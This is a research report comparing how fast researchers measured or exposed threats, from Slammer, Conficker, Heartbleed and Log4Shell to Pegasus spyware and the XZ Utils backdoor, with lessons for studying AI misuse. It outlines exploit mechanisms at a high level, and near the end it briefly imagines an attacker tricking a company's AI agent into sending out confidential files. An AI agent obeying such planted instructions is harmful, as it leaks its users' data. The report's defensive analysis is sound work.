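Cybersecurity researchers have several times measured a new threat within days, without first applying for funding. Four well-documented cases are the Slammer worm of 2003, the Conficker worm of 2008, and the software flaws Heartbleed (2014) and Log4Shell (2021). A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without users' help. These events did not involve AI, but researchers recorded them with unusually exact dates, which show how long each part of the work took.

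### Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that a researcher had found six months earlier and that Microsoft had already fixed. Within ten minutes it had reached more than 90% of the machines that still lacked the fix, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It infected at least 75,000 computers. The worm contained no code meant to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, so cash machines failed and airlines cancelled flights.

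The researchers tracked Slammer with network telescopes, which are ranges of internet addresses that somebody monitors but nobody uses. People have no ordinary reason to send traffic to an unused address, so most of what arrives there is suspicious. Slammer sent probes to random addresses across the whole internet. The team's telescopes effectively covered one address in 16,384, so they received about the same fraction of the probes, and the researchers could multiply their count by 16,384 to estimate the total. At its peak Slammer sent more than 55 million probes a second, of which the telescopes would have received roughly 3,400.

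The team's first technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. A rough calculation gives a similar speed. Each infected machine initially probed about 4,000 addresses a second, out of about 4.3 billion. If 75,000 of those addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, each infected machine would find a victim about every 14 seconds. Because new victims immediately started probing too, the total would double about every 10 seconds, or faster if more machines were vulnerable. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had doubled about every 37 minutes.

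Slammer spread so fast because it fit in a single 404-byte message and did not wait for a reply. Code Red had to open a connection to each target first and spent most of its time waiting for replies.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records for Spreading through the Internet* (2003) announced the technical report. The announcement is dated 3 February, but its text places the attack 11 days earlier, so the team took between nine and eleven days to produce the report. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues also prepared slides, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, for a meeting of network operators. The journal article followed that summer.

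The team already had almost everything it needed when the worm appeared. Two of its members had helped develop network telescopes a couple of years earlier to study another kind of attack. Three others had predicted very fast worms in a 2002 paper, so they knew what to look for. The University of Wisconsin had an unused network that logged every message it received, and other organisations contributed their records. Public agencies and companies already supported the researchers' work. The researchers didn't need permission from Microsoft or the worm's victims, because the telescopes only recorded messages sent to them.

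The measurements had gaps. The Wisconsin log, the most accurate, stopped about two minutes and 40 seconds after the start. Because of mistakes in the worm's random-number generator, many copies never probed the monitored addresses, so the team could give only a minimum for the number of infected machines. The team also could not find out where the worm had started. Setting up a telescope the following week could not have filled these gaps, because the traffic from the first minutes was gone.

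Even perfect measurements would have come too late to protect Slammer's victims. Many operators began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms had to work automatically. Officials could use their report only as evidence about future worms.

### Conficker, 2008 to 2010

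Conficker spread more slowly and lasted much longer. It linked infected Windows computers into a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls remotely. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how companies, researchers and internet domain operators tried to cut the attacker off from these machines.

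| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2008 | Microsoft releases an emergency fix for the flaw |
| 20–21 November | Conficker appears, and probes at one research institute's telescope rise from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 overnight |
| Late December | The institute, SRI International, estimates 1 to 1.5 million infections, and a second version appears |
| 28 January 2009 | A volunteer security group, Shadowserver, sets up a mailing list |
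| 3–4 February | Researchers, domain operators and law enforcement meet in Atlanta |
| 12 February | Microsoft announces the group, which has blocked Conficker's domains for the next ten days |
| Early March | Researchers identify a version that uses 50,000 domains a day |
| 1 April | That version starts looking for instructions, and the blocking holds |
| 7 April | The attacker sends an update by another route |

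Each day, Conficker generated 250 new web domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The attacker needed to register only one of them to command the whole network of infected machines. Several researchers worked out how the program generated the domains, so they could calculate future ones and register them first. They directed these domains to "sinkholes", servers that recorded every infected machine that connected, which let them measure the network while keeping the attacker from controlling it.

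The researchers had managed the technical part "with relative ease", yet nearly 12 weeks passed between Conficker's appearance and the first full block. In December and January, individual researchers were still registering domains one by one and paying for them. The organised effort began when Microsoft asked for help from the company that ran the .biz domains. That company asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. The group took shape at a conference in Atlanta that had already been scheduled for other reasons.

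Permission helped more than any likely grant would have. At an illustrative price of $7 per domain, registering 250 domains a day would have cost about $640,000 a year, and the later version's 50,000 a day would have cost about $128 million. No research funder would have paid that, but the organisations that controlled the domains could block them for little more than the cost of staff time. Earlier, in late 2008, the security company FireEye and its partners had no such help when they registered the domains of another botnet, Srizbi, and after about two weeks the money ran out and the criminals regained control.

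To counter the new version that appeared in March, the group needed permission from the operators of more than 100 national domains and had less than three weeks to get it. ICANN had no emergency contacts for many of them. Some operators wanted court orders, and a few said that complying would break their national rules. China agreed quickly, although it had seemed likely to be difficult. The vast majority of operators eventually cooperated.

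The group's members considered this and keeping the attacker from using the botnet for a major attack its greatest successes. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members, and all but one thought their group had largely or partly succeeded. This evidence probably favours the group, since it comes from its own members and core members reviewed the draft. It is also unclear what the attacker would have done without the group. Conficker's only known use was to send spam and sell fake antivirus software for a few weeks, and some researchers suspected that the attacker never planned anything larger.

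The members were harsher about their failures. They had cleaned hardly any infected computers, and between five and thirteen million still carried the first two versions a year later. In March the group missed two domains, or three according to another passage in the report, and more machines received the new version, which reached nearly a million in all. Missing a domain was more dangerous with the older versions, because every infected machine tried the full list of 250. Machines with the newer version each tried only 500 of the 50,000, so a single missed domain would have reached about 1% of them in a day.

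Most of the volunteers had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends. They expected a short emergency, and many burned out when it continued. Members suggested that two to five paid employees could have handled the daily lists. They also complained that the US government took their findings without sharing its own, although it did fund SRI's analysis of the worm. The national cyber response team, US-CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March.

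Many members of the Conficker group worked for security companies, so its work only partly counts as public-interest research. Because these companies competed with each other, the group stored most of the sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, a university that all sides trusted. Even so, members thought researchers had made too little use of the data.

### Heartbleed, April 2014

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt connections. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, along with the message's length, and get the same message back. A vulnerable server did not check that the length was correct. If an attacker sent one word and gave its length as 64 kilobytes, the server returned the word along with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

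A Google employee found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL on 21 March 2014. Google told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April, and a Finnish security company found the flaw independently the next day. The developers published the flaw and its fix on 7 April. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports that researchers at the University of Michigan began scanning the internet on 9 April, about 48 hours after the disclosure. Durumeric later said in a talk with the same title that the team had begun tracking the impact within hours.

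Researchers can also scan the internet, sending a harmless message to many addresses and recording the replies, rather than waiting for traffic to reach a telescope. The Michigan team already had ZMap, a program it had published in 2013 for scanning the whole internet, and was running daily scans of encrypted websites. It adapted ZMap to send a request with a stated length of zero. Patched servers ignored this request, but vulnerable ones replied with random filler, so the test identified them without reading any private data. The team also skipped networks whose operators had previously asked not to be scanned.

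The first scan covered the million most popular websites, and 11% of those that offered encryption were still vulnerable. The researchers estimated that between 24% and 55% had been vulnerable before the announcement. They also tested random samples of 1% of all internet addresses and estimated that two million servers remained at risk. Most repairs came within two weeks, after which progress almost stopped. By 4 June, 3.1% of the popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable.

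By 10 April the team was posting results on a public page, Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* (2014). This speed led to mistakes. On 14 April a reader pointed out that the page listed several safe mail servers as vulnerable, and the team corrected it the same day. More seriously, the scanner recorded a server as safe if the test timed out. The researchers later compared repeated scans and estimated that this error had hidden between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. The early counts were somewhat too low, but accurate enough to show that more than a million servers needed fixing.

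Durumeric and colleagues also used stored data to check whether attackers had known about Heartbleed before its announcement. Three research institutions had kept records of their network traffic for weeks or months, and a colleague had run a decoy server since November 2013. These records showed no attempt to use the flaw before 7 April, but attackers could still have targeted other networks or used the flaw at times the records did not cover.

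The first attempt in these records came about 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By the end of April the team had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. Two thirds of them, 3,964, came from a single public service that let people test whether a site was vulnerable, so a hurried report of "nearly 6,000 attacks" would have been misleading.

### The experiment with warnings

Three weeks after the announcement, a scan of the whole internet still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. The team decided to email the people responsible and find out whether this helped. It left out devices such as printers and security cameras, whose owners often had no fix to install, and two large organisations that did not manage the machines registered to them. About 150,000 machines remained. The researchers looked up the address each network publishes for abuse complaints.

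They then divided these contacts at random into two groups. The first group got an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to repair instructions. The second group got the same email on 7 May. Until then it served as a control group, showing how many operators would begin repairs without a warning. Dividing contacts rather than machines made sense because one operator may run thousands of machines and will probably treat them alike.

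After 24 hours, 20.6% of the warned operators had begun repairs, compared with 10.8% of the others. After eight days the shares were 39.5% and 26.8%. The team described this as a 47% increase, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 12.7 percentage points. The warnings therefore led about one additional operator to act for every eight emailed, or roughly 290 among the 2,308 contacts in the first group. With a random split of this size, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

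The team counted an operator as having begun repairs once it had fixed at least one listed machine, so the experiment does not show how many machines the emails protected. It also does not show how many operators would never have acted without a warning, because the control group got its own emails after nine days. About 57% of operators in each group had begun repairs within a couple of weeks of their warnings. At least 197 of the first emails never arrived, so the effect on people who received one was probably larger than the measured average.

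General publicity had not been enough, even for a flaw as well known as Heartbleed. All 17 operators who answered a short survey already knew about it and had taken some action, but many did not directly control the remaining vulnerable machines or had missed them in their own checks. The team's emails listed the specific addresses, which news coverage could not do. Researchers who also help with repairs can send evidence to the person able to act on it, then use the next scan to check whether that person did.

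Because the second group had to wait for its emails, perhaps another 290 operators started repairs later than they might have. The delay was partly excusable, because the researchers and many of their colleagues had assumed that mass warnings would be too difficult or would not work. Without a control group, the researchers could not have told how much of the rise in repairs was due to the emails. Now that they have shown a benefit, withholding warnings in a similar emergency would be harder to justify. Future researchers could compare two versions of the email instead.

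The experiment also shows that even careful scanning can offend people. Of the 59 operators who wrote back personally, 54 were positive, but two questioned whether the scan was legal.

### Log4Shell, December 2021

Log4j is a free component that many programs use to keep logs. In late 2021, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that it could treat logged text as an instruction. An attacker could put a special line of text where a website expected the name of a visitor's browser. When the site logged that line, Log4j would fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

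On 24 November, Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. A developer proposed a fix in the project's public code on 30 November, and the internet company Cloudflare later found traces of an attack from 1 December. Apache announced the flaw on 10 December. By then, attackers may have had more than a week to learn from the proposed fix, though nobody has shown that they did.

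In *The Race to the Vulnerable*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2022) studied what happened next with four small telescopes, one in the United States and three in Europe, each covering 256 addresses. An attacker who wants to send a web request first asks for a connection and waits for an answer, so a telescope that never replied would have been of little use. The team's software, Spoki, accepted the connection, recorded the first message and closed the connection after a few seconds. The researchers could then search the messages for the text that triggers the flaw.

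The American telescope recorded its first probe at about 23:00 UTC on 9 December, the evening before the announcement. The European telescopes recorded theirs at about 15:00 the next day. Shortly after midnight on 11 December, some senders in Europe were already disguising the text to get past simple filters. The largest wave came on 19 and 20 December, more than a week after the announcement, when the American telescope recorded over 40,000 messages a day. The European peak was about 3,000.

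The number of messages is a poor guide to the number of attackers. A single address in Russia sent about 80% of the American messages on those two days. Only 384 of the 2,023 senders appeared on both continents, so a telescope in only one place would have given a distorted picture of the attack. The team often couldn't tell attackers from researchers, because both send the same kind of first message. After the first weeks, it saw no more of the senders it could identify as harmless, but the malicious ones continued.

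The telescopes were already running when the first probe arrived, so nobody had to decide to start measuring. The German research ministry was partly funding the work, and CAIDA, the San Diego group behind much of the Slammer research, gave the team access to part of its telescope. The later steps were slower. When the team tried to download the attackers' programs in February 2022, most of the servers hosting them were gone. It recovered only a few samples, most of which installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

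The paper appeared in May, five months after the announcement. Security companies and government agencies had published warnings and lists of affected products within days, so operators did not depend on the paper, which was more useful for understanding how such attacks develop. The study also could not measure how many attacks succeeded, because a telescope has no systems to break into. Researchers have since studied the flaw again with the same type of instrument, in *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026).

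### Where the time went

| Stage | Slammer | Conficker | Heartbleed | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First minutes, 25 January 2003 | 20–21 November 2008 | Announcement, 7 April 2014 | First probe, 9 December 2021 |
| Deciding | Within days | Joint effort from late January 2009 | Within two days | Sensors already running |
| Money | Existing support | Volunteers, employers, waived fees | Existing federal grants | Existing German project |
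| Access and permission | Own and donated records | Domain operators' consent, February–March 2009 | No consent from scanned networks, but opt-outs respected | Own sensors and CAIDA's telescope |
| Study | Late January to early February | Worm analysis published 4 February | Scans from 9 April, emails from 28 April | December to February |
| Checking | Preliminary report, journal article in summer | Daily checks of domain lists | Corrections from 14 April, conference paper in November | By May 2022 |
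| Delivery | Early February | Full block by 12 February | Public page by 10 April, private warnings from 28 April | Paper in May |
| First sign to first public result or action | 9–11 days | About 12 weeks | 3 days | 5 months |

These cases mainly support the view that teams must be in place before a threat appears. The Slammer, Heartbleed and Log4Shell researchers already had their instruments and knew how to use them. Their most valuable data came from the first days or minutes, before a new team could have started work.

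Grant procedures may still be partly to blame for slow responses. These researchers didn't have to wait for a grant because earlier grants had paid for their staff and tools. The Srizbi case also shows that a response can collapse within weeks if nobody pays to continue it.

Conficker best supports the view that getting access and permission causes delay. Researchers understood the worm long before they could block it, and blocking it depended on organisations that had never handled such a request. Once ICANN and the domain operators agreed, the group could block thousands of domains a day. ICANN later created a formal procedure for waiving fees, so the next group should lose less time.

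Log4Shell shows that fast data collection does not by itself make a response fast. The telescopes recorded the first probe before the official announcement, but the full analysis did not become public until spring. The Michigan team avoided this delay by publishing rough numbers at once and improving them later. Its mistakes partly support concerns about accuracy, although the ones on its public page were easy to correct and did not change the main message.

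AI researchers can copy the prepared tools and the quick public page more easily than the access to data on attacks. Anyone with an unused range of addresses can watch for a worm, but only the developer can see how attackers use a commercial AI model. Scanning is more promising when criminals run open-weight models on exposed servers, or when companies connect AI agents to the internet without protection. Researchers could then look for the vulnerable machines and warn their owners, much as the Michigan team did.

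### Slow responses seldom become famous

These four cases are a biased sample, because prepared teams that overlooked a threat rarely write a paper about it and unprepared teams often have nothing to report. Only a team with sensors already running, for example, could describe Slammer's first minutes in detail. The published record would therefore look much the same whether preparation nearly always led to a fast response or did so only one time in ten.

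We know about a few slow or failed responses because accounts of successful ones mention them. Srizbi takes up less than a page of the Conficker report. One member of the Conficker group said that Zeus, another botnet, got so big because "we were all working on Conficker". If that is right, the success against Conficker partly caused the failure against Zeus, and a study of Conficker alone would miss that failure. Published investigations of spyware have a similar bias, since the small teams that do them mostly publish the cases they solved.

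A fairer test would start from a list of threats instead of a list of good papers. A researcher could draw 50 flaws at random from the 495 for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. The researcher would then record when an independent team first measured each flaw, if any did, and what that team already had in place. Most of the 50 would probably have no such study. Interviews with established teams about threats they noticed but did not pursue would help explain why.

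## How small teams exposed spyware and a planted backdoor within days

Researchers usually learn of spyware on one activist's phone only if the victim becomes suspicious and knows whom to ask, because the spyware causes almost no network traffic. An internet worm causes so much that anyone with a network telescope can see it.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studies digital spying on activists, journalists and other members of civil society. Several of its best-known investigations concern Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. In 2016 the lab took five days to get evidence of an attack to Apple, and in 2021 it took about six months. In 2024 one engineer, who did not work in security, found a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in software used on Linux computers around the world.

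### The texts to Ahmed Mansoor, August 2016

On the morning of 10 August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received a text message promising "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons. Another came the next day. Both contained links, which Mansoor forwarded to Citizen Lab instead of opening. According to Deibert (2025), who directs the lab, the researcher Bill Marczak saw the message when he checked his phone one last time before going to sleep.

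According to Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016), Marczak and his colleague John Scott-Railton recognised the web address from their list of servers they had linked to NSO Group. They typed it into a factory-reset iPhone running the same software version as Mansoor's. Nicholas Weaver, who had helped measure the Slammer worm, had supplied the phone. After about ten seconds the browser closed, and the phone began to install spyware.

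The link exploited three flaws that nobody had publicly reported. A company that buys such flaws had paid $1 million for a similar set the previous November. Citizen Lab sent its findings to Lookout, a mobile security company, which confirmed them. The lab told Apple about the flaws on 15 August, and Apple released a fix for iPhones on 25 August. Citizen Lab and Lookout published their reports the same day.

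Apple therefore had usable evidence after five days, and iPhone owners could protect themselves after fifteen. Apple didn't fix the same flaws on Macs until 1 September, so for a week attackers could read about flaws that Mac owners couldn't yet patch. Citizen Lab reduced this risk by withholding the malicious files, but Lookout had published a technical analysis.

### What the lab had before the texts arrived

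The lab had found NSO Group's servers about a year earlier, while tracking Stealth Falcon, a group that spied on critics of the UAE government. An email address connected one of Stealth Falcon's servers to three websites that imitated an Arabic site critical of the region's dictatorships. Each fake page contained an almost invisible frame that loaded another site. The researchers recorded how that site's server responded to requests and found 237 other servers that responded the same way. They searched partly with ZMap, the scanning program that the Michigan team had used for Heartbleed.

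Old scanning records helped identify the owner. At least 19 of the 237 servers had once returned a different, equally distinctive response, as had other machines. Web addresses registered to NSO Group had pointed to some of those other machines.

This map was useful but incomplete. Marczak said in a Citizen Lab press release (2016) that the team had tracked the servers for several months without seeing any spyware that communicated with them. The team needed a working link to see the spyware, but operators tend to disable such links after one click or a short time.

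The Mexican journalist Rafael Cabrera had received similar messages a year before Mansoor. He posted screenshots on Twitter in August 2015, but by the time the lab found the links, they were several months old and no longer delivered anything. If Cabrera's post counts as the first sign of the threat, Apple got the evidence after almost a year instead of five days.

Mansoor already knew and trusted the researchers at Citizen Lab, so he sent his messages straight to people who could use them. Attackers had targeted him every year since 2011, and Citizen Lab had helped him recover in 2012 after one infected his laptop with spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. A grant awarded in August 2016 would have come too late to build that relationship.

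Lookout's contribution was easier to arrange. Its analysts gave the lab a second opinion within days and kept studying the spyware while Apple prepared the fix. Lookout had a commercial interest in showing that phones need protection, but Apple repaired all three flaws, which is good evidence that the danger was real.

### FORCEDENTRY, 2021

In March 2021 Citizen Lab examined the iPhone of a Saudi activist, found that someone had hacked it with Pegasus, and obtained a backup. The backup contained the files that had let the spyware in, but the researchers did not recognise them until about six months later.

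During those months, the lab was also investigating attacks on Bahraini activists. It asked people at risk to forward their phones' logs and monitored a few people's internet traffic. Citizen Lab's *From Pearl to Pegasus* (2021), published on 24 August, reported that since February attackers had been using a new method that infected iPhones without the user clicking anything. Just before an infection, the software that prepares pictures in messages had crashed in one of two ways. The lab named the method FORCEDENTRY and, with the victims' consent, gave the crash logs to Apple, which began to investigate.

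*FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers then went back to the Saudi activist's backup and found 31 files with names ending in ".gif", the usual ending for an animated picture. Of these, 27 were copies of one Photoshop file and four were PDFs. The two formats matched the two kinds of crash. The lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix on 13 September.

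The attackers had been using FORCEDENTRY for at least seven months by then, and the six days between the lab's message and the fix made up only about 3% of that time. Faster grants or an earlier agreement with Apple would have saved little time. The slow stage was recognising evidence that the lab already had. A search for pictures in the wrong format might have taken only an afternoon, but the researchers had little reason to run one before they saw the crash logs from other phones. A larger staff might have gone back to the backup sooner, so money may have mattered indirectly.

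Some people were probably hacked because of the delay. Citizen Lab's *Pearl 2 Pegasus* (2022) found that a Pegasus operator hacked the phone of Mohammed Al-Tajer, a prominent Bahraini lawyer, on 2 September, eleven days before the fix. If the operator used FORCEDENTRY, a fix in August could have protected him.

Researchers can also detect attacks quickly. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes another attack that needed no click, which the lab found while checking the phone of someone who worked for a Washington-based civil society organisation. Apple released a fix the following week. Checking the phones of people at risk before they report a problem seems to be the most direct way to speed up detection, though it takes a lot of staff time and most checks presumably find nothing.

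### Why publishing uses up an advantage

The spyware company also learns from each report how the researchers found it. After Citizen Lab and Amnesty International published reports on Pegasus in 2018, NSO Group moved all its customers to new servers and began to use shared hosting, which puts dozens of unrelated websites at the same internet address. Citizen Lab's old method of scanning address by address then stopped working. To find the new servers, the researchers narrowed about six million web addresses down to 175. They published this method only when it could no longer detect Pegasus.

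They had also withheld the name of a process that the spyware ran on an Al Jazeera journalist's phone in a July 2020 attack. When the same name turned up in the FORCEDENTRY case, it helped them attribute that attack to NSO Group, because a copycat could not have learned the name from their reports.

AI evaluators face a similar choice. If they publish their test exercises, others can check their work, but developers may include the exercises in a later model's training data, deliberately or not. A team that keeps some exercises private can go on using them.

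Publicity is more dangerous for victims than for researchers. In a 2020 interview, a Bahraini activist described an earlier attempt to hack their phone. A government operator hacked the phone about six hours after the interview first aired.

### The backdoor in XZ Utils, March 2024

Many Linux systems depend on XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, described it as an unpaid hobby project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, traces how someone using the name Jia Tan took it over. Jia Tan began sending harmless improvements in October 2021. Other people, probably invented by the attacker, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

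| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Jia Tan releases a version with the backdoor |
| 26 February | Debian, a version of Linux, adds it to its development branch |
| 4 March | Red Hat's Linux versions start to show memory errors in the new code |
| 8–9 March | Jia Tan publishes a misleading repair, then a new version of the backdoor |
| 27 or 28 March | Andres Freund reports the problem to Debian |
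| 28 March | Debian returns to an older version |
| 29 March | Freund warns the public |

Freund, a Microsoft engineer, works on the database program PostgreSQL. He was measuring whether a colleague's change would slow the database by one or two per cent, and the results varied more than he liked. While looking for the cause, he saw that SSH, the program people use to log in to remote computers, was using a lot of processor time to reject login attempts from strangers. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

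In an interview with the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), Freund said he had stopped and restarted his investigation a couple of times. The extra login time was spent in a part of XZ Utils that should have had nothing to do with logins. He then remembered a strange memory error in the same code about a month earlier, which he had put aside because he was travelling. After a couple of hours he was sure something odd was going on, and he reported it a few days later.

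Freund first had to work out whom to tell. Coordinated disclosure normally begins with the product's maker, but here the attacker had planted the flaw through the maker's own account, so a private message to the project would probably have warned the attacker. Freund at first suspected a problem specific to Debian and wrote to its security team. Once he knew that the official release contained the flaw, he alerted a private mailing list for organisations that assemble and distribute versions of Linux.

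Red Hat, one of the largest distributors, dates the first message to 27 March, while Cox gives 28 March. Red Hat's date seems more likely, because its executives were briefed early on the 28th. The company brought in the US agency CISA, and 48 organisations were soon sharing findings through a common system. Debian had removed the backdoored version by the end of 28 March. Others withdrew it as soon as Freund's warning appeared the next day.

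Some members of the distributors' private list had wanted to publish immediately. Solar Designer (2024), a pseudonymous security specialist who helps run the list, proposed a one-day delay as a compromise. This gave distributors time to prepare safe versions, so many users could respond to the warning by installing an update, but it also left some users unknowingly exposed for another day. The delay was probably reasonable, since few ordinary systems had the backdoored version yet. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, it had reached some test versions of Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which updates continuously.

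### Luck and open source code

In a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". He happened to be measuring tiny differences in speed on a machine that strangers on the internet kept trying to break into. The attacker had also made the mistake of disguising the code so heavily that it ran slowly, and Freund thinks he would not have noticed a more efficient version. The attacker may have been in a hurry, because developers of another Linux component were about to remove the connection that let XZ Utils reach SSH.

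Luck probably had more effect on when the backdoor was found than on whether it would be found. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 engineers who encounter such a slowdown would trace it to its cause. If 100 engineers encounter it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If 5,000 do, the chance is more than 99%. But before that many engineers encountered it, the backdoor could have been installed on a vast number of servers, and the attacker might have fixed the slowdown.

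Open source code helped Freund mainly after he had become suspicious. He could build the program himself, compare different copies and follow it step by step, without asking anyone for access. His public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), included malicious code that another engineer had isolated and a third engineer's script for checking whether a computer was likely to be vulnerable. Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher and had left much of the code unanalysed, so readers knew where they could help.

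However, openness did not prevent the attack, and it gave the attacker a way in. For more than a month, nobody found the backdoor by reading the code. One part was hidden in files that looked like test data, and another was only in the packaged release, not in the public code that reviewers normally read. The memory errors had appeared in Red Hat's Linux versions more than three weeks before Freund's warning, but Jia Tan had explained them away. As with FORCEDENTRY, people had evidence of the attack well before anyone understood it.

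### The three cases stage by stage

| Stage | Mansoor, 2016 | FORCEDENTRY, 2021 | XZ Utils, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 August | Infection in March, exploit files by early September | Memory error about a month before the slow logins |
| Deciding | At once | Second look at the backup after crashes on other phones | Within hours of the slow logins |
| Money | Existing foundation and university support | Permanent research team | Freund's salary |
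| Access and permission | Links from Mansoor, a spare iPhone | The activist's consent | Public code, Freund's own machine |
| Study | 10–15 August, then continued | March to early September | A few days |
| Checking | Lookout, by 15 August | Apple, by 13 September | Distributors, 27–29 March |
| Delivery to those who could act | Apple, 15 August | Apple, 7 September | Debian, 27 or 28 March |
| Public warning | 25 August | 13 September | 29 March |

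None of these investigators had to wait for a grant or a company's permission, which supports the view that teams must be in place before a threat appears. Freund's case supports it only partly, because he had the right skills and tools but nobody had employed him to look for backdoors. A funder could hardly plan for such a discovery, but it could pay more people to investigate small oddities in important software.

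### How the work is paid for

Grants from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, and support from a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, helped fund Citizen Lab's work on targeted attacks in 2016. This money was available before Mansoor received his texts. Freund's investigation took a few days of his working time. He was a company engineer who came across the problem during his ordinary work, so this was not strictly public-interest research, but everyone could use the result.

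Collin had no such support. He told people who complained about his pace that he had long-term mental health problems and limited time. The attacker exploited this by offering help. Paying a second trusted maintainer might have prevented the attack for a small fraction of what the attack could have cost.

The Open Technology Fund, an American non-profit funded mainly by Congress, runs an emergency fund for digital security, the *Rapid Response Fund*, to support people who face online censorship and surveillance. According to its guidebook, the *Rapid Response Fund* aims to decide on applications within five days, and its average support is $5,000 to $25,000. Applicants fill in a single online form at any time of year. The Open Technology Fund typically pays up to $50,000 for work that lasts six months or less.

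Applicants can ask for services instead of money, including analysis of malware or of an attack on their computers. This can be faster, because a newspaper under attack would otherwise have to wait for the money and then find an expert. A fund for AI security could likewise sign contracts in advance with a few teams that have test software and access to models.

But a five-day decision would have been too slow for Mansoor's links, which might have stopped working in the meantime. An application made on 10 August would have received an answer on the 15th, when Citizen Lab was already contacting Apple. A $25,000 grant covers one employee for just under four weeks, at the yearly cost per employee that CNAS assumed for an American evaluation centre. It can help a victim recover or pay for one investigation, but it cannot maintain a team.

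The Open Technology Fund's rules would also exclude much research on AI, because they require a recent or continuing digital emergency and do not allow long-term projects. A journalist whose attacker had used AI might qualify, but a team that wanted to test how attackers could use a forthcoming model against journalists probably would not.

### Lawsuits, threats and funding cuts

The people who supply the evidence have faced the worst consequences. UAE authorities arrested Mansoor in March 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018. His activism had angered the government long before he contacted Citizen Lab about the texts, so it is unclear how much the report contributed.

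Researchers have faced pressure too. Netsweeper, a Canadian company whose filtering technology Bahrain uses to block websites, sued the University of Toronto and Deibert for defamation in January 2016 and dropped the case that April. Even a failed lawsuit can slow research, because the researchers have to spend time with lawyers. A university can usually pay for a defence, but a non-profit with ten employees might decide not to publish. In January 2019 the Associated Press reported that operatives using false identities had lured two of the lab's researchers to meetings and asked about their work on NSO Group, which denied any involvement.

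Emergency funders can also lose their own funding. In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid, including money for groups that provide digital security abroad. That March, the federal agency that passes Congress's money to the Open Technology Fund terminated the fund's grant, and the fund sued. An emergency fund with one main source of income can lose it just when a political crisis brings more applications. Several governments and foundations could share the cost, as they do in the Common Good Cyber Fund, but they would have to agree in advance on who may approve a payment within days.

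### Captured exploits and developers' records

Once Citizen Lab had captured the spyware meant for Mansoor, the lab could study it without NSO Group's cooperation. Lookout could examine the same files to check the lab's conclusions, and Apple could use the files to find the flaws. Anyone who has a captured exploit can study it, and it can remain useful for months, as the FORCEDENTRY files did while stored in a backup.

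Evidence that someone has misused a commercial AI model is usually in the developer's records. The victim may have a phishing email or malware, but neither normally shows whether a model helped to write it. The NYU team's PromptLock was an exception, because ESET could read its instructions to the model in the captured code. But when Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organisations, outsiders could not search Anthropic's records for more victims.

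The FORCEDENTRY case suggests why researchers need the records of such an attack and not just a developer's summary. Apple had the crash logs by 24 August and knew roughly what was happening, but it released a fix only after it received the files. Apple might have been close to a fix anyway. Still, an outside researcher who reads that criminals used a model to write ransomware has less to work with than Apple had with the logs, because the researcher usually has neither the criminals' prompts nor the model's answers.

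Developers have a great advantage over outside investigators because they can search all their users' activity at once. Citizen Lab, working phone by phone, identified nine Bahraini activists whose phones had been hacked. In 2019 WhatsApp connected NSO Group to two weeks of attacks on more than 1,400 phones. An AI developer that looks for misuse may similarly notice a campaign long before any victim does.

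Privacy makes this evidence harder to share than the evidence in the spyware cases. A phone's owner could agree to let Citizen Lab examine the phone and send its logs to Apple. A criminal will not give an AI developer permission to share their conversations, and the developer's records also contain the conversations of innocent people. A developer could let a few trusted researchers inspect records on its premises, but they would see only the records it had selected.

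Some evidence of AI misuse does belong to victims. If an attacker tricks a company's AI agent into sending out confidential files, the company may have a full record of what the agent read and did, which it can give to researchers without asking the developer. A hospital or town council in that position would need to know whom to contact, as Mansoor did. The researchers would also have to work quickly, because they can reproduce the attack only while the developer still offers the same version of the model.

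## How quickly AI threats have been studied since 2025 and what governments did

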